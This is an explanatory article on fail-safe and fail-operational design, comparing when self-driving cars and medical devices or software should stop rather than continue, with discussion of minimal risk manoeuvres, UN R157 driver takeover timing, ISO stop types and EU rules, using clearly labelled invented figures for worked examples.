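# Fail-safe design in self-driving cars and medical AI: when a system should stop rather than act

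## What fail-safe means, and how to compare stopping with carrying on

A fail-safe system is one whose failures lead to a state that causes little or no harm, usually a stop. Engineers applied the idea long before computers, and the usual example is the railway air brake, which George Westinghouse patented in 1869 and modern trains still use. Every car carries a reservoir of compressed air, and a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off as long as it holds full pressure. When the pressure drops, the stored air pushes the brakes on. The driver slows the train by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose or broken coupling also lets air out, so the train stops even if nobody notices the fault or sends a signal.

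This works because a stopped train is usually harmless. That depends partly on signals, which keep the next train out of the stopped train's section of line. Without them, the same brake would leave passengers at risk of being hit from behind.

An aircraft in flight has no such state. Shutting everything down at cruising height would be dangerous, so designers duplicate any part whose failure alone would bring the aircraft down. Large civil aeroplanes must have at least two engines, for example, and their wings carry loads along several paths. A ventilator, which breathes for a patient who cannot, has no such state either, because the patient dies within minutes if it is switched off. Systems that cannot safely stop at once have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure, perhaps at reduced performance.

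Engineers have used "fail-safe" and related terms loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found many papers on automated driving that didn't define them, and others whose definitions conflicted. They define a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, and assign an operability *o(f)* to any combination of faults *f*. If the system cannot stay in a safe state, *o(f)* = −1 and it is "fail-unsafe" for those faults. If it stays in a safe state but stops doing its job, *o(f)* = 0 and it is fail-safe. If it stays in a safe state and still does its job, *o(f)* = 1, and it is fail-operational at full performance or better and "fail-degraded" below that. A car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the trip continue at lower speed, is fail-degraded. Many other engineers also call such reduced operation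 fail-operational, and this wider sense is more useful when the question is whether a vehicle should keep moving.

A label of this sort applies to a system only for a particular set of faults. A car may be fail-safe against a dead camera and fail-unsafe against a dead camera plus a dead brake actuator. The label also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Stolte and colleagues describe a car with purely electronic steering, in which two motors move the steering rack. If motor A develops a fault and exerts no force, it has failed safely, but whether the whole steering system has failed safely depends on motor B. If B can supply all the force the car needs, the steering is fail-operational; if B is weaker but still strong enough for safe driving, the steering is fail-degraded. A part can therefore fail safely and still leave the larger system in danger. Similarly, a car that stops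 in traffic can reach a harmless state itself but endanger other road users.

### Driving automation and its fallbacks

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a driver must watch the road at all times and correct the car when necessary. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions. The person in the driving seat may look away but has to take over on request. At level 4 the car also handles its own failures, so the driving seat may be empty.

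At level 3 and above, the hardware and software that do the driving are together called an automated driving system (ADS). At levels 3 and 4, the ADS works only within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. An ODD might be mapped city streets in any weather except snow, or motorways by day.

The levels differ most in the fallback, which is what happens when the system can no longer do its task. At level 2 the fallback is a driver who should already be watching. At level 3 the car issues a transition demand, a signal asking the person to take over within a set time. At level 4 there may be nobody to ask, so the vehicle has to bring itself to a stop. This manoeuvre is called the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), and the stopped state at the end is the minimal risk condition (MRC). *Teleoperation Operational Design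 Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes J3016's description of the MRC as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Standards disagree on how poor a stopping place can be and still count as an MRC.

How a vehicle should stop depends on the fault and the road. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary for automated vehicles, gives two examples. A car on a fast road with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. A low-speed shuttle in a town, with damage to its forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), might halt where it is. The shuttle's fault is more serious and its surroundings are safer to stop in, and both are reasons to stop at once.

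Faults are only some of the triggers for an MRM. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30. Some are failures on board or conditions that degrade the driving, such as a software error, a lost radio link or flash ice. Others arise at the edge of the ODD, and the rest are things the designers never considered, including the behaviour of passengers. The reason for the MRM still matters after the car has stopped. European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave an MRC only once its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. The operator of a driverless car is usually elsewhere. In remote assistance, staff respond to the vehicle's requests or suggest a path without steering it directly. German and Swiss rules give the operator a similar task, checking and approving manoeuvres that the ADS proposes. The length of a stop therefore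 depends on people and radio links as well as on the car.

### Medical software and devices

Medical systems have no agreed levels like SAE's, but they can be distinguished in the same way, by who is left in charge when the system stops.

Some software only advises a clinician. A prescribing program that warns of a dangerous drug combination leaves the decision with the doctor, who can carry on if the program stops working. But a doctor who has come to rely on the warnings may take the absence of one to mean that the prescription is safe. A program that blocks the order until someone overrides it does more than advise, because the block delays treatment.

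Other software issues results on its own, such as a reading of a retinal photograph that no doctor has yet seen. It stops by abstaining, which means giving no answer when a case is too uncertain, usually because the model's confidence is below a set threshold. Abstention is called deferral when the case passes to a named person or service. The share of cases the model answers is its coverage. Abstaining avoids a wrong answer, but the patient still has no diagnosis and the disease may get worse in the meantime.

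Other devices deliver treatment in a closed loop, in which a sensor takes a measurement, software works out a dose, a pump delivers it, and the sensor measures the effect. Insulin pumps are the familiar example. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and too much can leave a person unconscious, so suspending delivery when glucose runs low is safer than continuing. Unlike a ventilator, which has no harmless off state, an insulin pump can stop safely for a while, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for many hours becomes dangerously ill from high blood glucose.

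### Weighing a stop against carrying on

These cases share a structure. Stopping is better than carrying on when

*harm of continuing > harm of the stopping manoeuvre + (risk per minute while stopped × minutes until someone resolves the stop) + harm to others from the delay*

Each quantity is an expected harm, calculated by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its severity and adding the results. This fits the usual engineering notion of risk. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and safety as the absence of unreasonable risk.

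The harm of continuing depends on how far the vehicle still has to go and whether it will get there. *Multi-criteria Decision-making of Intelligent Vehicles under Fault Condition Enhancing Public-private Partnership* (2022) uses a probability distribution to model how far a faulty vehicle can still drive. A vehicle that continues to the next exit may therefore break down on the way, perhaps in a worse place than where it could have stopped earlier.

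Stopping carries its own risk, which people tend to overlook. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, studied what happens when a car driven remotely by a person loses its radio link and brakes to a standstill with an ordinary driver close behind. They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit and simulated what followed. The lead car slowed at 3.41 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but well short of the physical limit. In one version, the driver behind braked equally hard after a fixed reaction time. If that driver reacted within one second, 8% of the scenes ended in a collision. With a two-second reaction time, 49% did. Under a different driver model, in which the driver adjusts speed to the gap ahead, the figures were 9% and 73%.

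Halving the lead car's braking cut the collisions sharply, to about 1% at one second and 19% at two with the simpler driver model. These percentages are shares of starting scenes, not crash rates for real roads, because the simulation leaves out how often links fail and how often another car is close behind, and one of the two driver models was built for studying traffic flow. The study does show that ordinary following distances leave little room for an unforeseeable stop. A driver behind can see a red light or a child at the kerb, but not a lost connection. Gentler braking has its own risks, since a car that takes longer to stop may hit something in front or drift out of its lane.

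English motorways offer a large if imperfect body of evidence on the risk while stopped. Some are all-lane-running motorways, where the former hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane and a car that breaks down between emergency lay-bys may have to stop in live traffic. The risk of a moving vehicle hitting a stopped one is higher there than on motorways with a permanent hard shoulder, according to *Smart motorways stocktake* (2023), a progress report from National Highways, the company that runs the network. Stopping on a hard shoulder is also dangerous. One in 14 motorway deaths between 2016 and 2020 happened on one, according to *Sunday Telegraph on stopped vehicles* (2023), National Highways' reply to a newspaper article.

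None of this gives a risk per minute stopped. The Independent reported that crashes involving a stopped vehicle on all-lane-running motorways killed or seriously injured an average of nine people a year from 2016 to 2020, or 0.19 per hundred million vehicle miles. That rate is based on the miles everyone drives, not the time vehicles spend stationary. National Highways said that by 2023 detectors on these motorways were picking up around 1,900 stopped vehicles a month. Dividing nine casualties a year by a year of stops at that rate gives a crude risk of about one death or serious injury per 2,500 detected stops. This estimate is good to an order of magnitude at best, because the years do not match, the network grew in between, and the detectors miss some vehicles.

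The same data show why looking at only one kind of harm can mislead. Motorways without a permanent hard shoulder have a higher rate of collisions with stopped vehicles than conventional motorways, but a lower rate of collisions between moving vehicles and lower overall rates of death and serious injury. Collisions with stopped vehicles make up only 3.9% of all collisions on England's main roads.

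The number of minutes is the part an operator can most easily change. National Highways set out to cut its traffic officers' average response time from 17 minutes to 10 on all-lane-running stretches where the emergency areas are more than a mile apart, and reported that it had done so. A remote assistant may resolve a minor problem much faster if the driverless car has a working radio link, but a car with a dead power supply has to wait for a tow truck.

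Stopping can also harm people who have nothing to do with the vehicle. During severe weather in Austin, Texas, in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as their safety design intended and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), which collects this and similar incidents, points out that the stationary cars also reduced how far ahead human drivers could see. The obstruction can continue after help arrives. The traffic model in *Multi-criteria Decision-making of Intelligent Vehicles under Fault Condition Enhancing Public-private Partnership* treats a broken-down vehicle first as a fixed bottleneck, which is smaller if there is a shoulder, and then as a slow-moving one while it is towed.

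Safety standards have struggled to account for such harm. Under ISO 26262, a hazard comes from malfunctioning behaviour, and harm means injury to people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that a car that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can delay a fire engine without any malfunction, causing a kind of loss these definitions were not really designed to cover. They propose a definition of loss that includes "negative societal externalities". BSI has moved some way in this direction. Its 2020 definitions of the MRC referred to crashes or collisions, while those since March 2022 refer to "a collision or other loss".

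Stopping has similar consequences in medicine. A medical AI stops by withdrawing a treatment or an answer. The patient may then wait days for an appointment, and patients further down the queue wait longer while the clinician looks at the case.

### One fault, two places to stop

Suppose one of a car's forward sensors fails on a motorway, 10 kilometres before the next exit. The car can still detect what is ahead, but less well. The numbers that follow are invented. One unit of harm is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is killed or seriously injured. Driving on to the exit carries 100 units of harm.

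| Invented figures, in units of harm | Hard shoulder | Live lane |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping manoeuvre | 10 | 40 |
| Collision risk while stopped, per minute | 1 | 10 |
| Harm to others from the delay, per minute | 0.5 | 5 |
| **Total if rescue takes 2 minutes** | 13 | 70 |
| **Total if rescue takes 10 minutes** | 25 | 190 |
| **Total if rescue takes 40 minutes** | 70 | 640 |
| **Driving on to the exit instead** | 100 | 100 |

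For the same fault, with help ten minutes away, the car should stop if it can reach the shoulder (25 against 100) but keep going if it can only stop in its lane (190 against 100).

Stopping in the lane is better than driving on only if rescue takes less than four minutes. The stop counts as 40 units for the manoeuvre plus 15 for each minute of waiting, and driving on counts as 100. If a remote assistant can clear the problem in two minutes, stopping in the lane totals 70 units. If rescue takes 40 minutes, it totals 640, more than six times the figure for driving on. Stopping on the shoulder is better than driving on in both cases, and remains so for waits of up to an hour.

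A short typical rescue time can mislead. If nine stops in ten end within two minutes and the tenth lasts 40 minutes while the car waits for a truck, the average wait is 5.8 minutes. That puts the expected harm of stopping in the lane at 127 units, about half of it from the rare long stops. The car should therefore drive on, even though most stops would have turned out well.

A serious enough fault can outweigh all of this. If the car had lost every forward sensor, driving on might cause 5,000 units of harm, and the car should then stop in the lane even if rescue were 40 minutes away. Rules such as "never stop in a live lane" and "always stop when in doubt" would therefore both be wrong.

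Real vehicles often have a better option than either column of the table. If the shoulder begins 500 metres ahead, driving there at the same risk per kilometre adds 5 units of risk, and waiting there ten minutes for rescue adds another 25. The total of 30 is lower than for either stopping immediately or driving all the way to the exit. This is the practical case for fail-operational design in cars, which keeps the vehicle working just long enough to stop somewhere reasonably safe.

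The arithmetic treats the risk per minute as constant, though it can change as traffic builds up or night falls. It also adds together harms to different people, and Koopman and Widen object to using such a total alone to decide whether a system is acceptably safe. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths overall while doubling pedestrian deaths. Many people would still reject those cars. On their view, safety means meeting a set of constraints, of which a low total risk is only one. A city might reasonably insist that cars clear the lane for a fire engine, whatever collision risk the software estimates. That seems right, but constraints can only rule options out, and somebody still has to compare the harms of the options that remain.

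### Why a minimal risk condition need not be a safe state

"Minimal" in MRC means the least risky state that the vehicle can reach from where it is, which can still be a bad one. In the example of the car that has lost all its forward sensors, stopping in the lane with a ten-minute rescue comes to 190 units, against 5,000 for driving on, so stopping is plainly the right choice. But if a regulator had decided that anything above 50 units was unreasonable, the stopped car would still be well short of a safe state.

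Stolte and colleagues point out that a draft of ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, equated a minimal risk condition (MRC) with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 kept the two apart. They favour the separation because an MRC is simply wherever the vehicle's safety mechanisms bring it, and the risk there may exceed what people accept. Kröger and Brettin agree, and apply this to the motorway, where a stop in a traffic lane is not usually considered safe because the stopped car is so much slower than the traffic around it. In a town the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stationary vehicles. An MRC can also become riskier over time, since a shoulder that was acceptable on a quiet road may stop being so as the traffic changes.

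Moving a car out of a poor stopping position is also risky. Kröger and Brettin mention that the remote operator's connection may drop partway through the move, that a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and that drivers who have got used to a stationary car do not expect it to set off. The operator may have to choose between staying and moving when both are unacceptable.

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of MRCs to match the different ways it can degrade. According to Kröger and Brettin, Gyllenhammar and colleagues would judge an MRC by how often vehicles resort to it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. The comparison above already includes the position and the speed of resolution. Adding frequency means looking at the whole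 fleet rather than a single stop. A lane stop may be tolerable if it happens once in the life of a thousand cars, but would not be if it happened every afternoon at the same junction.

It also moves part of the decision much earlier. Kröger and Brettin suggest removing a stretch of road from the ODD if the only stop available there would be unacceptable, even if the car can drive it perfectly well. Brettin and colleagues apply the same principle in their proposal for vehicles that rely on remote operators, allowing a vehicle to go only where it could still carry out an adequate MRM on its own after losing the connection. A car that follows this rule avoids some roads it could have driven without incident, because once it is on them, stopping and carrying on may both be bad options.

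## Handing control back to the driver on the motorway

At level 3, the fallback is the driver, who may have spent the past half hour watching a film. Karakaya (2024) notes in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich, that SAE's levels allow a level 3 car to have an automatic stop as a backup but do not require one.

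*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is stricter. It covers "automated lane keeping systems", which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. These systems must stop the car if the driver does not respond. Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to meet the international requirements, with Drive Pilot in December 2021, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*.

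### From the first warning to standstill

The car must recognise when it needs the driver to take over. For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway at an exit, it must issue its transition demand early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver does not respond. It must issue the demand as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. The same applies if a failure leaves the car unable to meet the regulation or if the driver unbuckles.

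A driver who has dozed off is harder to detect. The car may treat a driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. The rules therefore allow up to 45 seconds between the last sign that the driver is available and the demand.

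| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal, with a sound or vibration; shuts off films and other entertainment on its own screens; carries on driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration |
| Up to 10 seconds | May slow down, but does not stop unless the situation requires it |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins the MRM: turns on the hazard lights, makes the signal more urgent and brakes, aiming for no more than 4.0 metres per second squared |
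| Standstill | Switches the system off, leaves the hazard lights on and stays put until the driver acts |

Ten seconds is the minimum, and a manufacturer may allow more. The figure comes from the 2023 text, and the later changes listed in GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, are about other matters. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) describes an adopted supplement on restarting the system and changing lanes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes proposals, due for a vote in March 2027, on safety management and national traffic rules.

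In the ten seconds before braking starts, a car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres. It then takes about 35 metres and four seconds to stop at the maximum deceleration of 4.0 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres before braking and takes another 163 metres and nine seconds to stop. The people inside have ten seconds' notice of the braking, but the hazard lights come on only when it starts, so the driver behind may have none. The limit is also slightly higher than the 3.41 metres per second squared at which Brettin and colleagues' simulated cars, on an urban road, were often hit from behind. Above 60 km/h the regulation allows only systems that can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre (MRM), which gives them a chance of reaching the shoulder.

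During the ten seconds allowed for the driver to take over, the car still has to deal with obstacles itself. For a system that drives at 130 km/h, the United Nations rules require sensors with a forward range of at least 150 metres, which the car covers in about four seconds at that speed. The sensors may therefore detect a stationary lorry much less than ten seconds before the car would reach it, and the car has to brake whether or not the driver has responded. If gentle braking is not enough, it may brake as hard as it can or swerve. If one sensor fails, the car must keep driving on the others throughout the transition, so it has to be fail-operational, in the wider sense of the term, for at least that long.

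After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre (MRM) at once and brake harder than the usual limit of 4.0 m/s². Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures they treat as severe.

### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. The broadest set of figures it cites comes from a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues. The mean time was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest was almost twice the minimum in the UN regulation.

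Takeovers in real cars can look much faster. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers. That figure is probably a poor guide to how quickly customers would take over, since test drivers are usually there to watch the road.

Secondary tasks tend to lengthen takeover time, as *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* concludes, but the size of the effect varies with the task and the traffic. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, at 120 km/h with seven seconds to respond, young drivers without a secondary task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds in either condition. Reading may add more. Li and colleagues (2018) recorded means of 3.61 seconds for younger drivers who were reading and 4.33 seconds for older ones,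 but the situation was less urgent and the drivers may have taken their time.

Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. In Wu and colleagues (2024), they took an average of 2.07 seconds when allowed three seconds and 3.47 when allowed eleven. A short average from an urgent experiment therefore shows how fast people can move under pressure, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave with ten seconds and a car that is still driving competently.

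The closest match to the UN limit in the review is a 2015 study by Melcher and colleagues, which gave drivers ten seconds to take over at 100 km/h. The median takeover time was 3.5 seconds, and the slowest driver took 6.7. These results are encouraging, but small experiments cannot rule out rare failures. If 24 people take part and all respond in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 takeovers without a failure.

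### Why the average is the wrong figure for a time limit

Takeover times are skewed to the right, with most drivers responding within a few seconds and a minority taking far longer. The time limit for taking over has to suit that minority, and the mean gives almost no information about them. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an earlier review that found most takeover research still reported means.

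Suppose two groups of drivers both have a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. In each group the times follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5 in group A and 0.8 in group B, so B's times are more spread out. Everything here except the mean is invented.

| Time allowed | Group A: share too slow | Group B: share too slow |
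|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (the mean) | 40% | 34% |
| 7 seconds | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| 10 seconds | 0.2% | 2.1% |

If the time limit were set at the mean, more than a third of drivers in both groups would miss it, with slightly fewer misses in group B. With a ten-second limit, group B would miss it about ten times as often as group A. Over 100,000 transition demands, that is roughly 2,100 automatic stops instead of 200, even though both groups have the same mean.

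A better method is to choose an acceptable share of misses and find the time that achieves it. For one miss in 100, group A needs 7.7 seconds and group B needs 12.7. The acceptable share depends on where the automatic stop that follows a miss would leave the car.

Liang and colleagues describe the time budget as the time until the car would reach the limit of what it can handle if it kept the same speed. In many studies that limit is an obstacle, so a driver who takes over too late crashes. The results still help estimate how many people respond within ten seconds, but the crash rates do not apply directly to a car that can stop itself.

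### What happens after the driver takes the wheel

A driver can respond in time without understanding the traffic. In a 2013 simulator study, Gold and colleagues found that drivers given seven seconds to take over still had poor awareness of their surroundings. Drivers with less time respond sooner but tend to overreact.

Drivers also need time after their first input to steady the car and choose what to do. Li and colleagues (2021) tested margins of three to six seconds between that input and the limit of the system's abilities, and found that four seconds was the shortest margin that kept the collision rate below their threshold. Liang and colleagues subtracted the typical takeover time from the time budget recommended in each of ten studies. On average, takeover took 2.65 seconds and 6.00 seconds remained, so most of the recommended time falls after the driver's first input.

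The UN regulation does not guarantee that margin. A car could time its takeover request so that, if the driver did not respond within ten seconds, it would brake at 4.0 m/s² and stop just short of a planned exit. A driver who took over just before the braking began would reach the exit about two seconds later at 60 km/h, or four and a half seconds later at 130 km/h. Manufacturers can avoid this by making the request earlier, but drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues favour a time budget that adapts to the driver and the traffic, consisting of a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. Such a system would need to predict takeover times accurately for slow drivers, who need the extra time.

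Researchers do not agree on how to score the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators. One is the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre, and a longer time normally counts as better. But drivers often achieve a longer time by braking abruptly, which could endanger the car behind.

Sleep affects both the speed and the quality of a takeover. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) had 24 people nap in a driving simulator during automated drives of 20, 40 and 60 minutes, then woke them with a request to take over within 30 seconds. The road was straight and empty. Drivers woken from the lightest stage of sleep took longer to take over than drivers who were already awake. After deeper sleep the delay was not statistically significant, but drivers made more errors once they were driving. A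 system that checks only whether the driver takes over in time could therefore hand control to someone who is not yet able to drive well.

Participants had been told to sleep no more than four hours the night before, so the study measured the effect of sleep on people who were already tired and did not isolate the effect of drowsiness. Its findings on light sleep are the more relevant ones for the UN rules, because a driver who has shown no sign of being awake for 45 seconds has probably only just dozed off. That driver then has at least ten seconds to respond, a third of the time Tomzig and colleagues allowed.

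### Drivers who interrupt the stop

Some drivers respond only once the car has started to stop. In a 2021 simulator study by Karakaya and Bengler, more than half of the drivers intervened during a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). Because the car was already making a controlled stop, a hurried swerve into the next lane could cause a collision.

Karakaya's thesis contains four studies of this phase. The first asked people what they thought of different minimal risk manoeuvres shown on video. The second tested whether blocking the driver's input would reduce collision risk, the third tested a display to help drivers decide what to do, and the fourth examined the stop from surrounding drivers' point of view. Across the studies, drivers often wanted a different manoeuvre from the one the car performed, which Karakaya identifies as the main reason they intervened. Helping drivers consider traffic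 in neighbouring lanes could reduce the risk in some circumstances.

Drivers also interrupt other automated manoeuvres. Becker and colleagues (2022) found that between 15.7% and 25.5% intervened when a simulated car braked hard for another vehicle cutting in, and that this could lead to collisions. People may be more cautious in a real car. On a test track, 36 people rode in a vehicle that appeared to drive itself and braked or steered to avoid a box in its lane. They looked at the box but mostly did not intervene, and those who did intervened safely. But an avoidance manoeuvre ends quickly, while an MRM can leave the driver in a live lane, with more reason to want to move.

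Locking the driver out, which SAE's standard permits in level 4 cars, would prevent a bad swerve but would also stop a good driver from moving the car out of a dangerous stopping place. As a compromise, the United Nations rules let the driver switch the system off during a minimum risk manoeuvre (MRM) by taking hold of the wheel, but only if the car also classifies the driver as attentive. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel can slow the car further, but the system stays on and keeps steering.

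That protects better against a driver who presses a pedal when startled than against one who changes lanes carelessly. The car may count drivers as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, even if they have not checked the mirrors. Such a driver could take over and steer into a vehicle alongside. The regulation lets the car suppress an input that it detects would cause an imminent collision, so preventing such a crash depends largely on how well the car detects vehicles in the next lane.

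### Level 3 cars in late 2026

The two best-known systems have largely disappeared from new cars. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, for dense traffic at up to 60 km/h. It raised the limit to 95 km/h at the end of 2024, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the American version worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Mercedes left the system out of the revised S-Class and EQS in 2026, citing weak demand and high costs.

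BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series in March 2024, also for speeds up to 60 km/h. According to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026), the company confirmed in March 2026 that the revised model would not have the system, because too few customers had bought it to make it profitable. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that both German systems were still on the market, but with very limited availability. Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported that in November BMW was still not offering level 3 on the revised 7 Series.

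Reports of what Mercedes will do next conflict. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company will skip level 3 and go straight to level 4. Auto.cz reports that Mercedes's head of driver assistance said in June that the company was not giving up on level 3, and that a version for 130 km/h is in development with no firm date. A car that could drive itself at that speed would be more useful than one that can do so only in traffic jams, but harder to stop safely.

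The cars hold data that could show how well these handovers work. Under the UN regulation, each car must record every transition demand and its cause, every MRM and every time the driver switches the system off, with times accurate to a second. National law governs access to these records, and the regulation's section on data storage does not require totals to be published. Published figures from other vehicles are less useful. The 1,143 manufacturer cases give response times but do not show how customers behave, and *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* uses level 2 cars, in which drivers often take over without being asked.

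In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The authority would then have 14 days to upload the reports to a shared database. These reports could reveal dangerous handovers, but calculating how often drivers fail to take over within the ten seconds would also require a count of all the uneventful handovers.

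## Where a self-driving car should stop: standards, the UN rules of 2026 and road studies

When a driver does not respond to the ten-second warning, or when a car has no driver, the car has to find somewhere to stop. The choice depends on which parts of the car still work and what stopping places are available. Engineers have classified the possible stops in some detail. Most lawmakers have avoided ranking them, although China recently did.

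### ISO's types of stop

The international standard for these manoeuvres is ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving*. ISO published it in July 2024, and it applies to light vehicles at levels 3 to 5. An early proposal for the standard, described in BSI's *Intelligent transport systems*, had five types of stop.

| Type in the early proposal | Where the car stops | What the car has to control |
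|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight stop | Wherever braking brings it to rest | Speed |
| 2. In-lane stop | In the lane it was already using | Speed and steering |
| 3. Adjacent-lane stop | In the next lane | Speed and steering |
| 4. Shoulder stop | On the shoulder | Speed and steering |
| 5. Parking-lane stop | In a parking lane | Speed and steering |

The published standard divides stops into two groups, traffic-lane stops and road-shoulder stops. It sets requirements and test procedures only for the two simplest types, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. Part 2 will cover the shoulder stop, now numbered type 3. ISO registered Part 2 as a new project in August 2024, and it was still at that stage in late 2025. The series will have no test for the shoulder stop, which takes the car out of traffic, until ISO finishes Part 2.

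Under the standard, the car selects the type of stop that best suits its condition and the surrounding traffic. The standard also covers switching types partway through. The choice depends largely on what each stop needs. A car that has lost its steering can only brake, so it must make a straight stop. A car that can steer and detect lane markings but has lost its side and rear sensors can stay in its lane but cannot safely leave it. A shoulder stop needs all of those functions, enough power to reach the shoulder, and a way to tell that the shoulder is clear.

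A fallback that stops the car in a straight line can be adequate in a traffic jam but dangerous at motorway speed, because the car may leave its lane on a bend. Suppose a car on a bend with a radius of one kilometre brakes at 4.0 metres per second squared with its wheels pointing straight ahead. From 60 km/h, it drifts about 0.6 metres sideways relative to the lane before it stops, and probably stays between the markings. From 130 km/h, it drifts about 13 metres, which is more than three lane widths.

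ISO describes the aim as stopping in the safest achievable way, which is often not the quickest. The car may break traffic rules to reduce risk, for example by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. Collision avoidance runs separately and in parallel, so a car slowing gently can still brake hard if something appears in front of it.

A car can also stop in its lane without performing an MRM. If a failure disables the ADS completely, a separate vehicle function may bring the car to a controlled stop along its existing path, which ISO calls a "failure mitigation strategy". *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, makes the same distinction and gives the example of an ADS that loses its main power supply and then its backup. The two kinds of stop look identical to a driver coming up behind, but only the MRM counts as reaching a minimal risk condition (MRC), so a count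 of MRCs would miss some of the worst stops.

The standard does not cover how a car should detect its own failures or what should trigger an MRM because, according to ISO, there are many possible triggers and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. It does say that an MRM applies only when the ADS cannot continue driving. A temporary halt, such as a pause while conditions change, is not an MRM if the car remains within its operational design domain (ODD). But two cars with equally dirty cameras could respond differently, one stopping and the other driving on, and both comply with the standard. The standard therefore gives manufacturers little help in deciding whether a car should stop or continue, though it helps them make a stop less harmful.

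### What European Union law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's rules for driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that work in a predefined area, vehicles that run on a fixed route between hubs, and cars that park themselves. It defines a minimal risk condition (MRC) as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) as one that minimises risk by stopping the vehicle "in a safe condition". It treats the MRC as that safe condition.

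Those definitions are hard to reconcile, since a stop in a motorway lane can reduce the risk without being safe. The regulation's definition of unreasonable risk doesn't resolve this, because it compares the overall risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in a similar service. A fleet could therefore meet the test on average while some of its vehicles stopped in very dangerous places.

Once a vehicle has stopped after an MRM, the regulation lets an operator ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whatever functions still work. The operator can be on board or, if it is safe, remote, but the ADS does the driving. At 6 km/h a vehicle covers 100 metres a minute, which is enough to clear a junction, but it would take ten minutes on a live road to reach a lay-by one kilometre away.

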